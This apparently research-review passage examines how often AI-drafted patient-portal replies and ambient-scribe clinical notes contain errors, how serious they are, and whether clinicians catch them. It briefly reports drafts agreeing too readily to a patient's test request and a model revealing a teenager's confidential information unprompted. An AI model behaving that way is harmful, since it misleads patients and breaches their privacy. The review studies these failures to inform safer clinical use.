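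*Use of a Medical Communication Framework* reported more faults in drafts by the older GPT-3.5. Two physicians at Ohio State University analysed 201 drafts and found at least one shortcoming in about 73%. At least one physician marked the information as not meeting the patient's need in 58 drafts (29%) and as wrong in 21 (10%). One draft answered a patient's question about donating a kidney with information relevant to donating blood.

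Unlike most of the drafts in the Dartmouth study, Ohio State's included follow-up questions for patients. However, 37% of the drafts for general messages contained questions that were redundant or out of place, such as one about a minor problem when the patient had a more important one. Another fault was agreeing to requests too readily. For example, one draft agreed to a patient's request for a particular blood test, although the doctor needed to find out more first.

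Many of these faults wouldn't injure anyone. A patient who gets an answer about the wrong kind of donation will probably write again. The two physicians would still have used, at least in part, 57% of the drafts for general messages and 45% of those for clerical ones. But they saw only the message and the draft, so they couldn't have noticed if a draft contradicted the patient's chart. In the pilot that produced these drafts, however, two of the six doctors dropped out early, and the other four all voted against adopting the tool.

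*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined more recent drafts, which Stanford's system wrote for real patients between October 2024 and January 2025. A physician checked 100 of them against the available chart information and found at least one error in 57. Fifty-four drafts had mistakes in clinical reasoning.

The 57% probably overstates how often Stanford's drafts contained errors, because the researchers chose the 100 drafts so that error-detection software had flagged about half of them. A basic version of the software flagged only 22% of a broader sample of 1,570 drafts. If all 50 flagged drafts in the physician's sample had errors, so did seven of the 50 unflagged ones, or 14%. Applying these rates to the broader sample gives an overall error rate of about 33%. If flagged drafts were no more likely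 to contain errors than unflagged ones, the rate would be 57%. By this rough calculation, at least a third of the drafts contained an error, but one physician did all the checking and didn't rate how harmful the errors were.

Drafted replies can often contain errors yet rarely cause serious harm. Hu and colleagues describe a study in which five urologists considered only 47% of GPT-3.5's replies to 100 patient messages acceptable, but rated the potential for harm as minimal.

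Drafted replies can also harm patients by revealing confidential information. In another study from the same review, GPT-4 answered messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. Parents and other adults can also write from these accounts, and the model recognised them only 76% of the time. In two cases, less than 1% of the replies, it revealed confidential information that nobody had asked for. Though rare, such a disclosure could badly hurt a teenager who had confided in a doctor.

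### Human replies can be harmful too

A harm rate for drafts is hard to interpret without one for replies that clinicians write themselves. Chen and colleagues didn't measure the clinicians' rate in Boston, but Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, compared specialists' answers with a model's, using 50 questions that radiation oncologists in European hospitals had noted down at work. Three experienced specialists answered all of them, and so did OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3. The physician who had submitted each question then judged its answers without knowing their source.

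These physicians considered 16% of the model's answers (8 of 50) and 13% of the specialists' answers (19 of 150) potentially harmful, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The three specialists gave four, seven and eight such answers. The 16% can't be compared with Boston's 7%, because the questions came from doctors, not patients, and the physicians rated harm only as yes or no. But the result suggests that replies from a careful human might also have carried some of the risk in Boston's drafts.

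Hu and colleagues describe a small study in which 13 retina specialists rated answers to 21 questions like those patients send. The specialists found GPT-4's answers about as safe as those written by experts.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have rated how much harm portal replies drafted by a 2025 or 2026 model could do if sent unedited. The Dartmouth study included such models but didn't rate harm. Tallman (2026), in *Language-Level Safety Risk in AI-Generated Patient-Facing Messages*, found a safety risk in more than half of a set of simulated messages, but this includes problems such as overconfident wording and advice outside the message's proper scope, which may or may not lead to clinical harm.

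Chatbots' answers to general health questions offer a rough comparison. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (2026), reviewers classified 28 of 300 answers about diabetic nerve pain (9.3%) as unsafe or potentially unsafe, and considered the problem major in six (2% of all answers). The rate of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for ChatGPT to 15% for Doubao, though the differences between the five chatbots could be due to chance. Unlike drafted replies, these answers weren't based on a patient's chart.

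The Mayo Clinic's study of 51 cancer patients' messages, *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, comes closer because it used real messages from early 2026. Clinicians judged that about 70% of the drafts from the hospital's own two systems needed no editing. Those systems ran on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers didn't check every draft for errors, and they say they did not establish clinical safety.

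The clinicians nevertheless mentioned several errors in their comments. Drafts from Epic's tool and both of the hospital's systems advised one patient with prostate cancer to repeat a PSA test (a blood test used to monitor the disease) every six months, which was wrong for his situation. A Gemini draft mentioned a medication that wasn't in the patient's chart, and another told a patient to fast before a PSA test, which isn't necessary. The study's ratings don't distinguish a nuisance such as needless fasting from an error that could do real harm, such as a wrong schedule for cancer tests.

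Even a proper harm rating would depend heavily on the rater. The Mayo clinicians agreed fairly well on whether a draft was empathetic (average weighted kappa of 0.61), but much less on whether it was correct (0.25).

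## How often are scribe-drafted notes wrong, and how serious are the errors?

Two recent audits each found errors in about a third of notes drafted by ambient scribes. In the audit of real visits, doctors thought about 5% of the drafts could have led to serious harm if left uncorrected. Other published error rates range from under 2% to over 95%, largely because researchers count different things. These figures describe drafts, so they don't show how many errors remain in signed notes.

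### Doctors' ratings of their own drafts

In a pilot at UC Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes from real visits in July and August 2024. Taylor and colleagues asked them to check some of the drafts for four kinds of error and to rate the severity of each from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if uncorrected). The physicians rated 356 drafts.

| Kind of error | Drafts affected | Drafts where it rated 4 or 5 |
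|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

An accidental inclusion is something someone said during the visit that doesn't belong in the note or that the draft attributes to the wrong person. For example, one draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Bias means the draft includes or leaves out something in a way that could lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group.

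The table contains 142 errors, and physicians rated 119 of them (83.8%) as mild to moderate, a severity score of 1 to 3. The other 23 were serious and appeared in 19 drafts, or 5.3% of those rated. Given sampling error alone, the true share could be about 3% to 8%. If the rated drafts were typical, the scribe produced roughly 400 drafts with a serious error during the two-month pilot. Hallucinations were less common than omissions but more often serious, though the numbers are small.

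Errors rated 4 included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the doctor's plan, and a false statement that a patient had diabetes. The ratings aren't very consistent because they depended on each physician's judgement of the particular case. For example, wrongly stating that a patient was on methadone got a 3, while leaving out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed got a 5.

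Taylor and colleagues say that 337 of the 356 drafts (94.7%) were free from significant errors, meaning errors rated 4 or 5. Only 242 drafts (68%) had no error rated 1 or higher, and these apparently include drafts with errors that physicians considered negligible. One draft contained advice about substance abuse that the doctor had never given, but the doctor rated this error 0, so it doesn't seem to count as a hallucination in the totals.

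In the pilot, the vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, and physicians left 143 of them (14.9%) unedited. The study doesn't link those data to the error ratings, so the 143 notes may have contained many errors or none. Physicians probably edited many drafts that had no errors, perhaps for style, since 68% of the rated drafts had none but only 15% of notes went unedited.

### Who chose the drafts

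The 356 drafts are not a random sample. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to rate ten drafts on each of two days, expecting this to cover most of the physician's visits on those days. Despite reminders, most physicians rated fewer than 20, and the median was 11. A busy doctor might have skipped the long, complicated notes, where errors seem more likely, or might have made sure to report a draft that was badly wrong. We can't tell from the study which happened more often. The physicians had also volunteered to try the scribe early, and about three-quarters of them worked in family or internal medicine.

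The physicians judged the drafts against their memory of the visit, typically about four hours later, but more than 21 hours later for a quarter of the drafts. A doctor who has seen other patients in the meantime may not notice that a detail is missing, so the true rate of omissions could be higher than 18%.

On the other hand, the survey defined omissions broadly, as anything missing from the draft that the physician would have included if she had written the note herself. This would cover findings that nobody said aloud, so some of the 18% may be gaps that better software couldn't fix.

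### Errors in scripted visits

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) reports a much higher rate from a simulation at MedStar Health, a health system in the Washington area. The researchers turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher read the patient's part and a medical resident read the doctor's, with one of two commercial scribes running. Each scribe produced 22 drafts, which the residents then checked for errors.

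In one study, 31 of 44 scribe-drafted notes (70%) contained errors. There were 127 errors in total, or about three per note across all 44. The two products made nearly the same number of errors, but the mix differed. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Text that was irrelevant or in the wrong place made up 6% of the first product's errors and a quarter of the second's.

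The residents were better placed to find errors than the doctors at UC Davis, because that was their task and they had just read the whole conversation aloud, which made omissions easier to notice. They also counted minor faults, such as a draft that dwelt on a patient's steroid injections when these didn't matter. Nobody rated the errors for severity, so we can't tell from the 70% figure how many drafts were dangerous.

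### One note in three

The other audit with a rate of about a third is much larger and relies mainly on AI models to find the errors. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient. British clinicians talked to actors in 57, another 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40. One product wrote two versions of each note, bringing the total to 565. No clinician edited or signed the notes, so the study counts errors in drafts.

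The researchers wanted to search widely for errors and then discard any that were debatable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times. Each of the first 11 passes targeted one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a confusion of left and right, and the last covered anything else. The search produced 13,678 possible errors, of which the model rated 5,898 important enough to check.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then checked each of the 5,898 possible errors against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject one if there was any defensible reason to. When they disagreed, a third model decided. The models confirmed 618 of the possible errors, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) had at least one confirmed error.

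The 618 findings include many repeats, because two passes could find the same mistake. When a model grouped findings that a single correction would fix, about 265 distinct errors remained. A simpler method that compared the wording of the findings gave between 352 and 529. The repeats don't affect the share of notes with an error.

Many of the errors would be hard to spot without knowing what happened in the consultation:

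- A doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the draft recorded half that dose.
- A patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the draft listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.
- A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the draft recorded an aspirin allergy. If the patient was having a heart attack, another doctor might withhold aspirin because of it.
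- A doctor said during a phone call that he or she couldn't examine the patient, but the draft described the rash under "physical examination".
- A doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but the draft said the thumb splint had been applied.

Some of the other errors would be less likely in a hospital. The scribes had no access to a patient record, and when a name was inaudible or the patient's sex was unclear, they sometimes invented these details. One draft called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. The scribes also replaced words such as "yesterday" with invented calendar dates. Excluding the invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

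### How much the standard matters

Fox and colleagues also tested how much their result depended on the instructions they gave the reviewing models. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review them again under a more inclusive standard, which was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before signing, even if the point was minor or arguable.

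| Reviewer and standard | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, inclusive | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the same notes and the same model, the share of notes with an error rose from 28% under the strict instructions to 97% under the inclusive ones. Even under the strict instructions, using GPT-5.5 alone would have roughly doubled the headline rate. Fox and colleagues say that neither standard gives the true rate, which seems right because they measure different things. The strict rate is closer to the share of drafts with an error that is hard to dispute, while the inclusive rate is closer to the share that a careful doctor would want to change.

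The human checks don't settle which standard is better. A physician who co-wrote the paper agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed findings, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 she reviewed. But the researchers had mixed in 13 possible errors that the panel had rated important but then rejected, and the two reviewers considered all of those genuine too. Either the panel was too strict, or clinicians tend to agree that something is an error once somebody has flagged it.

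Of the 617 confirmed findings that received a grade, 476 (77%) were "critical" on the study's written severity scale, meaning that they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. This percentage can't be compared with the 16% of errors rated 4 or 5 at UC Davis, because Fox and colleagues discarded most of the less important errors before grading, whereas the UC Davis doctors graded every error they reported.

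All four researchers work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so they stand to gain if hospitals decide that scribes need more testing. They used none of the company's products in the study, and they published their instructions to the models, all 618 findings and the supporting transcript passages. But the scribe vendors' terms prevented them from publishing the notes, so outsiders can't check the findings against the full drafts.

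### Why published rates differ so much

The same performance can look excellent or poor depending on the unit counted. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences in notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of staged consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The researchers all worked for Tortus, a company that makes a scribe.

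In the study's 450 notes, 191 of 12,999 sentences contained a hallucination, or about 0.4 per note. If the hallucinations were scattered at random, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. There were 1,712 omissions, or nearly four per note, though they made up only 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

Fox and colleagues used consultations from the same collection and found an error in 43.4% of the notes. This is about 30 times Tortus's hallucination rate, mostly because Tortus's rate is not expressed per note. The comparison is still imperfect because the studies used different software and Fox and colleagues also counted other kinds of error.

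Other studies count errors in still smaller units. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* counted individual pieces of information in simulated medication histories, such as a drug's name or strength. A scribe that used video as well as audio got 46 of 2,160 wrong, or 2%. In one of the 46 errors, the scribe recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

| Source | Consultations | Who judged the notes | Errors |
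|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Real | The patient's own doctor, from memory | 32% of drafts, 5.3% with a serious error |
| Biro | Scripts of real visits | Residents who had just read the script aloud | 70% of drafts |
| Fox and colleagues | Staged | AI models with the transcript | 31% of drafts |
| Asgari and colleagues | Staged | Two doctors with the transcript | Hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences, omission of 3.45% of transcript sentences |
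| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* | Simulated medication histories | Comparison with a human-written reference | 2% of data points |

Reviewers also define errors differently. A draft might say that a patient has diabetes because she takes metformin, a common diabetes drug, although nobody mentioned the disease. Some reviewers would call this a hallucination and others a reasonable inference. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor's study in which counting reasonable inferences as supported cut the share of notes with a problem from 35.2% to 9.1%.

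Omissions are even harder to define, because a good note leaves out most of what people say. Fox and colleagues' panel didn't count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere in the note, even in the wrong section. It confirmed only 6% of possible omissions, compared with 32% of possible errors in doses and measurements, which are easier to verify. This probably explains much of why omissions made up 23% of its findings but 54% and 83% of the errors in MedStar's two products.

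The error rate also depends on how serious an error must be to count. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and found omissions with every one, yet rated all of their notes good or excellent. In the Tortus study, 17% of omissions were major, meaning they could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 44% of hallucinations. As at UC Davis, hallucinations were rarer than omissions but more likely to be serious. Omissions still accounted for 286 of the 370 major errors because they were so much more common.

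Staged consultations may produce higher or lower error rates than real ones. Actors and researchers tend to speak clearly and stick to the point, which should help the software. But in a test, the software often isn't given the patient's chart, which a scribe in a hospital may be able to use. The script also matters. In Fox and colleagues' study, the share of notes with an error ranged from 13.5% for one group of researcher-written consultations to 43.4% for the recordings with actors.

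Who checks the notes matters just as much. The patient's own doctor knows what she saw and meant, but she relies on memory and may be well disposed towards a tool she chose to try. The clinicians in the Hawaii pilot also audited their own notes, and they reported errors that Harvey and colleagues describe as infrequent. An outside reviewer with a transcript can check every word but doesn't know about anything that wasn't said aloud. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of a set of AI notes, while clinicians working without its help found them in only 6.2%. In another study they cite, ten clinicians judging whether flagged errors were real agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (a coefficient of 0.24, on the same scale as kappa).

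Finally, the software can change the error rate. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 set-ups, most of them different ways of instructing GPT-4. In one, the model first had to list the facts in the transcript and then write the note from that list. This produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with four for a simpler prompt, and accounts for more than a quarter of all the hallucinations in the study. The 1.47% rate is therefore an average that includes designs no vendor would sell. A hospital's rate could also change whenever its vendor updates the product.

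For these reasons, one can't tell from the published rates whether scribes are improving. UC Davis tested a product from 2024, and Fox and colleagues tested products from the summer of 2026. Both found errors in about a third of drafts, but their methods differ so much that the agreement is probably a coincidence.

### How people's notes compare

The most direct comparison with human-written notes comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. Researchers recorded five staged primary care visits and had 11 AI scribes and 18 people write notes from the recordings. The people included physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters, who didn't know who had written each note, scored each one on ten qualities, for a maximum total of 50.

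People scored higher than the AI scribes in all five cases. The gap was largest for a patient with back pain, with average scores of 43.8 for people and 20.3 for the scribes (HealthDay, 2026). People also scored significantly higher in two other cases, including one about chest pain, according to a news report on the blog Awesome Capital (2026).

Awesome Capital also reports that the back pain recording had substantial background noise. The people heard the same noise, so the comparison was fair, but the scribes' low score may reflect poor speech recognition more than poor note writing. NEJM Clinician adds that two of the visits included accented speech and that in one the patient and clinician wore masks. As many as four of the five recordings may have been harder than usual for speech recognition. These are reasonable tests because clinics can be noisy and patients do have accents, but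 five cases are too few to show how the scribes would perform in ordinary practice.

The scores measure the quality of a note rather than count its errors. The scribes trailed most in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, by more than a point out of five in each. An accurate note could lose points for rambling, and a wrong dose might take only a few points off an otherwise good note. The scale also may not be very reliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note on the original version of the scale barely correlated (r = 0.07). Averaging over several raters, as the veterans' study did, reduces this problem.

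By contrast, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a small trial in an outpatient department in which AI notes scored higher than clinicians' own notes for the same appointments, averaging 37.1 against 34.6 out of 40. The AI notes scored higher for thoroughness and organisation but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). The trial compared only 18 pairs of notes, so the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. *For the record* also reports that AI notes generally do well on organisation and thoroughness, two of the qualities on which they did worst in the veterans' study.

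The results may conflict as much because of the clinicians as because of the software. Clinicians in the outpatient trial wrote their notes during ordinary work, perhaps in a hurry. Those in the veterans' study wrote theirs for researchers and may have taken more care. If so, scribes could write better notes than a rushed clinician but worse notes than the same clinician taking more time.

Few studies have used the same test to count errors in AI-drafted and physician-written notes. Fox and colleagues describe one by a scribe vendor, in which reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about hallucinations. The reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. Physicians seem unlikely to make things up in a fifth of their notes, so some of the apparent hallucinations may have been true statements that the reviewers couldn't verify. The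 same could be true of some of the AI notes, which makes the 11-point difference more informative than either figure.

Asgari and colleagues conclude that a well-designed scribe can make fewer errors than people. They cite earlier research in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions each. One of their best set-ups produced three hallucinations and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or about 0.1 and 2.2 per note, and none of the omissions were major. But different reviewers counted the errors in the human-written notes, perhaps by a different standard. The researchers also refined their prompts by testing them repeatedly on the same consultations, so the software might perform worse on new ones.

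Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the transcripts and checked them in the same way. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes but fewer omissions, so neither set was clearly better. This is a fairer test, but the clinicians hadn't met the patients, so they couldn't add the observations that make their usual notes valuable.

All of these comparisons also treat the AI draft as the final note, although a clinician is supposed to correct it first. The comparison that matters to patients is between the edited draft and the note the doctor would have written alone. Whether the edited draft contains fewer errors depends on how many of the scribe's errors the doctor finds.

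## Do clinicians catch the errors in drafts?

Clinicians catch some of the errors in AI drafts, but it is hard to say what share. The edits in a signed note show only what the clinician corrected, so finding missed errors requires comparing the note with what happened in the visit, or giving clinicians drafts with known errors. A few small experiments suggest that quick review removes many errors but not all.

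### Why errors are easy to miss

At the UC Davis rate of 5.3%, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one draft a day with a serious error. In *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, Bala (2026) argues that a scribe that is nearly always right is dangerous because doctors are tempted to stop checking its drafts, whereas they would stay alert if it were wrong half the time. Bala works for a medical billing company, and the article is commentary, not research.

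Doctors also follow suggestions from a system that is often wrong, so the rarity of errors can't fully explain why they miss them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. All of them could see the mammograms, so they had the information they needed to disagree.

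Wrong suggestions can also affect treatment. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Both studies tested a single label rather than a page of prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent writing makes automation bias worse, but it found no studies that tested this directly. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, says in an interview published in The Hospitalist that AI tends to fill gaps with plausible-sounding language, which can hide an omission.

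Omissions are hard to spot, even in a badly written note, because nothing on the page prompts the doctor to look for them. She can compare a wrong dose with what she remembers prescribing, but to notice a missing symptom she has to recall the conversation herself, which gets harder as the day goes on.

### Nine eye surgeons and 144 questions

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of answering patients' questions about cataract surgery. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian hospital group wrote some answers from scratch, edited some of GPT-4o's drafts directly, and revised others by telling the model what to change. Three doctors answered each of the 144 questions, each using a different method. The doctors then rated one another's answers without knowing which method had produced them.

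| | From scratch | Direct editing | Instructions to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts the doctor changed | – | 34 of 144 (24%) | 51 of 144 (35%) |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| Average length (characters) | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50 seconds | 85 seconds |

The doctors found some real errors. One patient had asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye, and the draft said no. One doctor, who was editing the text directly, changed this to say that needles are a standard part of some steps. Another told the model to delete the first sentence, which removed the false statement but apparently left the question without a direct answer. A different draft told patients to fast for six hours before surgery. That advice is for general anaesthesia, but cataract patients usually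 have a local anaesthetic and need to fast for only two hours.

The study can't show what share of errors the doctors caught, because nobody rated the drafts before the doctors edited them. Doctors left most of the drafts unchanged, so the low number of harmful ratings mainly reflects the quality of GPT-4o's text. The answers written from scratch may have done worse partly because they were so short. One answer rated poorly for harm told a patient that complete bed rest wasn't recommended and that they could resume daily activities, without mentioning any precautions.

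Corrections were a minority of the edits. Sharma and colleagues counted 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content, 63 deletions of redundant detail and 43 additions. One doctor called the drafts a "maze of information" and said it wasn't trivial to read eight lines and decide what to change.

The clearest sign of automation bias came from a doctor who said he had edited only where he strongly disagreed. He left in a draft's advice that patients wait one week before washing their hair in the bath. He would have said two weeks, but he thought the advice was "not completely wrong". Another doctor said that the AI answers "can manipulate our thinking".

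The doctor with the two-week rule didn't overlook the difference but noticed it and decided to let it go. The timings also suggest that doctors usually read the drafts. When doctors edited directly, the averages imply that they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged. These drafts were around 60 words long, which takes about 15 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. More time might help doctors notice errors, but it wouldn't necessarily make them correct advice they considered good enough. Doctors in the Boston simulation also kept most of GPT-4's advice when they edited its drafts.

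Sharma and colleagues write that instructing the model to revise a draft takes less effort than editing it directly, but is less precise and introduces errors. The doctors found instructing the least demanding method, but when they wanted to change a draft, it took them longer than writing an answer from scratch. They gave 134 instructions to revise 51 answers, and two answers needed seven each. In five cases the model didn't do what the doctor had asked, including one where it deleted the second sentence of an answer instead of the third.

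The doctors generally noticed these mistakes because the software marked additions in green and deletions in red. Direct editing gave them exact control over the wording but left informal phrasing, punctuation errors or bad grammar in nine answers. Answers revised by instructing the model had none, and the raters also considered them slightly less harmful. Instructing the model may therefore be slower but no less safe, provided that doctors can see its changes.

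### Errors that survive editing

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested editing under time pressure at NYU Langone Health in New York. The study used the hospital courses of 100 patients, the parts of their discharge summaries that describe what happened during the stay. For each patient, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) read the chart for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each of two versions, one written by the patient's own doctors and one by an AI tool. The residents didn't know which was which.

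Senior doctors then compared the edited versions, with two doctors judging each pair. In 52 of the 200 comparisons (26%), they judged that the physician-drafted version contained less invented or erroneous content. They preferred the AI-drafted version on this measure in 19 comparisons and saw no difference in 129. Most of the differences were slight, and the senior doctors attributed many of the AI's errors to awkward language or events in the wrong order. The edited AI drafts were more complete, and overall quality was about equal.

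Editing didn't make the AI versions as accurate as the physicians' versions. We can't tell what share of the errors the residents caught, because nobody counted the errors before the editing. Residents changed 32% of the AI text and 45% of the physicians' text, which could mean that the AI text needed less work or that the residents were less inclined to question it. The tool could also process only a limited amount of text at once, so it worked from summaries of summaries, which often had events in the wrong order. Newer models may not have this weakness.

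*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in Seoul in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand, then took an hour's break and edited AI drafts for the same cases. An audit of the 50 unedited drafts found six omissions and one hallucination, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the hallucination, and the least experienced one left it in.

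Five out of six is 83%, but with so few observations the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The reviewers also had an advantage because they had written a note on the same patient earlier in the session. Song and colleagues don't report whether the physicians restored the six omitted items, but they found that 58% of the corresponding handwritten notes left out the same items, which suggests that many of the omissions were unimportant.

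Editing may have made the Seoul drafts slightly less accurate. Three other physicians, who didn't know how each note had been written, rated the unedited drafts 4.45 out of 5 for correctness on average, compared with 4.38 for the edited drafts and 4.20 for the manually written notes. Editing also lowered the score for completeness but made the notes more concise. The raters agreed poorly on correctness, and the difference between edited and unedited drafts was no longer significant when the researchers used only each rater's first 50 cases. Still, editing can make a draft worse if the doctor cuts something useful.

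Evidence from live use is mostly about errors that clinicians noticed. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, for example, covers errors they corrected in notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) analyses 428 survey responses from 279 physicians. Some reported wrong immunisation records and invented diagnoses or examination findings. Others said that the scribe prevented mistakes they might have made by typing while listening.

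The self-audits that Harvey and colleagues arranged in Hawaii have the same limitation, because a doctor who missed an error when she signed the note may well miss it again.

### How many serious errors might get through?

A rough calculation can illustrate how many serious errors might remain in signed notes. Suppose, using figures from UC Davis, that 53 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and that doctors sign 15% of drafts unedited, whether or not they contain an error. About 8 of the 53 errors (0.15 × 53) then pass untouched. If review catches 80% of the other 45, a rate assumed purely for illustration, about 9 more remain. The total is about 17 errors, or one in every 60 notes.

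The weakest assumption is that doctors are equally likely to leave good and bad drafts unedited. A doctor who finds a serious error in a draft will normally change it, so unedited drafts should contain fewer errors than average. Bala treats the 15% of notes left unedited at UC Davis as a sign that doctors are becoming less vigilant, but all of those notes could have come from the roughly two-thirds of drafts with only negligible errors or none.

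Notes signed unread may instead contain more errors than average, since a doctor who is running late may skip reading the longest and most complicated ones. The table shows how the total changes with these assumptions.

| Serious errors in the unedited notes | Review catches 50% of the rest | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 11 | 3 |
| As common as in other drafts | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| Twice as common as the average | 34 | 23 | 18 |

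Unedited notes add little to the total number of missed errors if doctors catch only half of the errors in the notes they edit, but account for most of that total if doctors catch 95%. A hospital with careful reviewers would therefore gain more by finding out whether anyone reads the unedited notes than by asking everyone to review more thoroughly.

All of these totals may be too low, because the 53 serious errors include only those that the UC Davis doctors recognised. Clinicians are also most likely to miss those same unrecognised errors in an ordinary review.

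### After the note is signed

The harm done by residual errors depends on more than their number. In *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter to a medical informatics journal, Sorin and Klang (2026) argue that researchers should follow notes after signing. Another clinician may read the note, a referral may summarise it, and a later note may copy parts of it. Orders, billing codes and other AI tools may also rely on it. If a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know it was discussed. If the scribe records a wrong dose, the next medication list may repeat it.

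Doctors were spreading errors by copying old notes into new ones long before AI drafts existed. In a letter that reports no data, Sorin and Klang call for studies that trace information from the visit through the draft and the signed note to later referrals, orders and summaries. At each step, researchers would check whether the information was still correct, whether anyone had fixed it, and whether it had affected the patient's care. Such studies could separate errors that someone corrects a week later from errors that change treatment.

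In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) tested one step of this process without patients or practising doctors. They took 300 hospital records from a research database that predates AI drafting. A language model rewrote a passage in an existing note to suggest, as an open possibility, a diagnosis that the record didn't support. A second model then summarised the hospital stay from the whole record. For comparison, it also summarised a version of the record with the same rewritten passage but without the added diagnosis.

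The false diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of the summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it was one that rarely does, though the difference could be due to chance. Five other models repeated between 3% and 31% of the false diagnoses, depending on the model and the kind of diagnosis. Summaries that repeated the diagnosis nearly always kept it as a possibility rather than stating it as a fact. Standard measures of summary quality didn't detect the change.

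A possible diagnosis can still cause trouble. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 cases and judged that 14 of the planted diagnoses were truly unsupported. Seven of these reappeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of those were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. But the main model dropped at least three-quarters of the planted diagnoses, so errors don't always carry over. Liu and colleagues tested only one round of summarising, and in a hospital a doctor would be supposed to check the summary.

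AI text can also affect later summaries when nobody has planted an error in it. In the same study, the researchers added AI-written summaries to the records until the summaries made up half of the text. Another AI model then rated the accuracy of the final summaries nearly half a point lower, on a five-point scale, than when the added text was copied from human notes. The effect was modest, about half as large as the variation between repeated runs on the same record. Rephrasing human notes with AI did no measurable harm, so the problem seems to be what AI summaries include and leave out, not their style.

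### Tools to help reviewers

**Links to the source.** After the New York experiment, Small and colleagues worked with Epic to add citations to the AI's hospital courses, so that a doctor can check each fact against the original note. An AI scribe could similarly link each sentence to the relevant part of the transcript. *Traceable Text* (2024) reports a usability study of medical record summaries that linked to their source passages. With the links, people answered questions about the records faster, and when a summary contained hallucinations, their answers were much more accurate than without the links.

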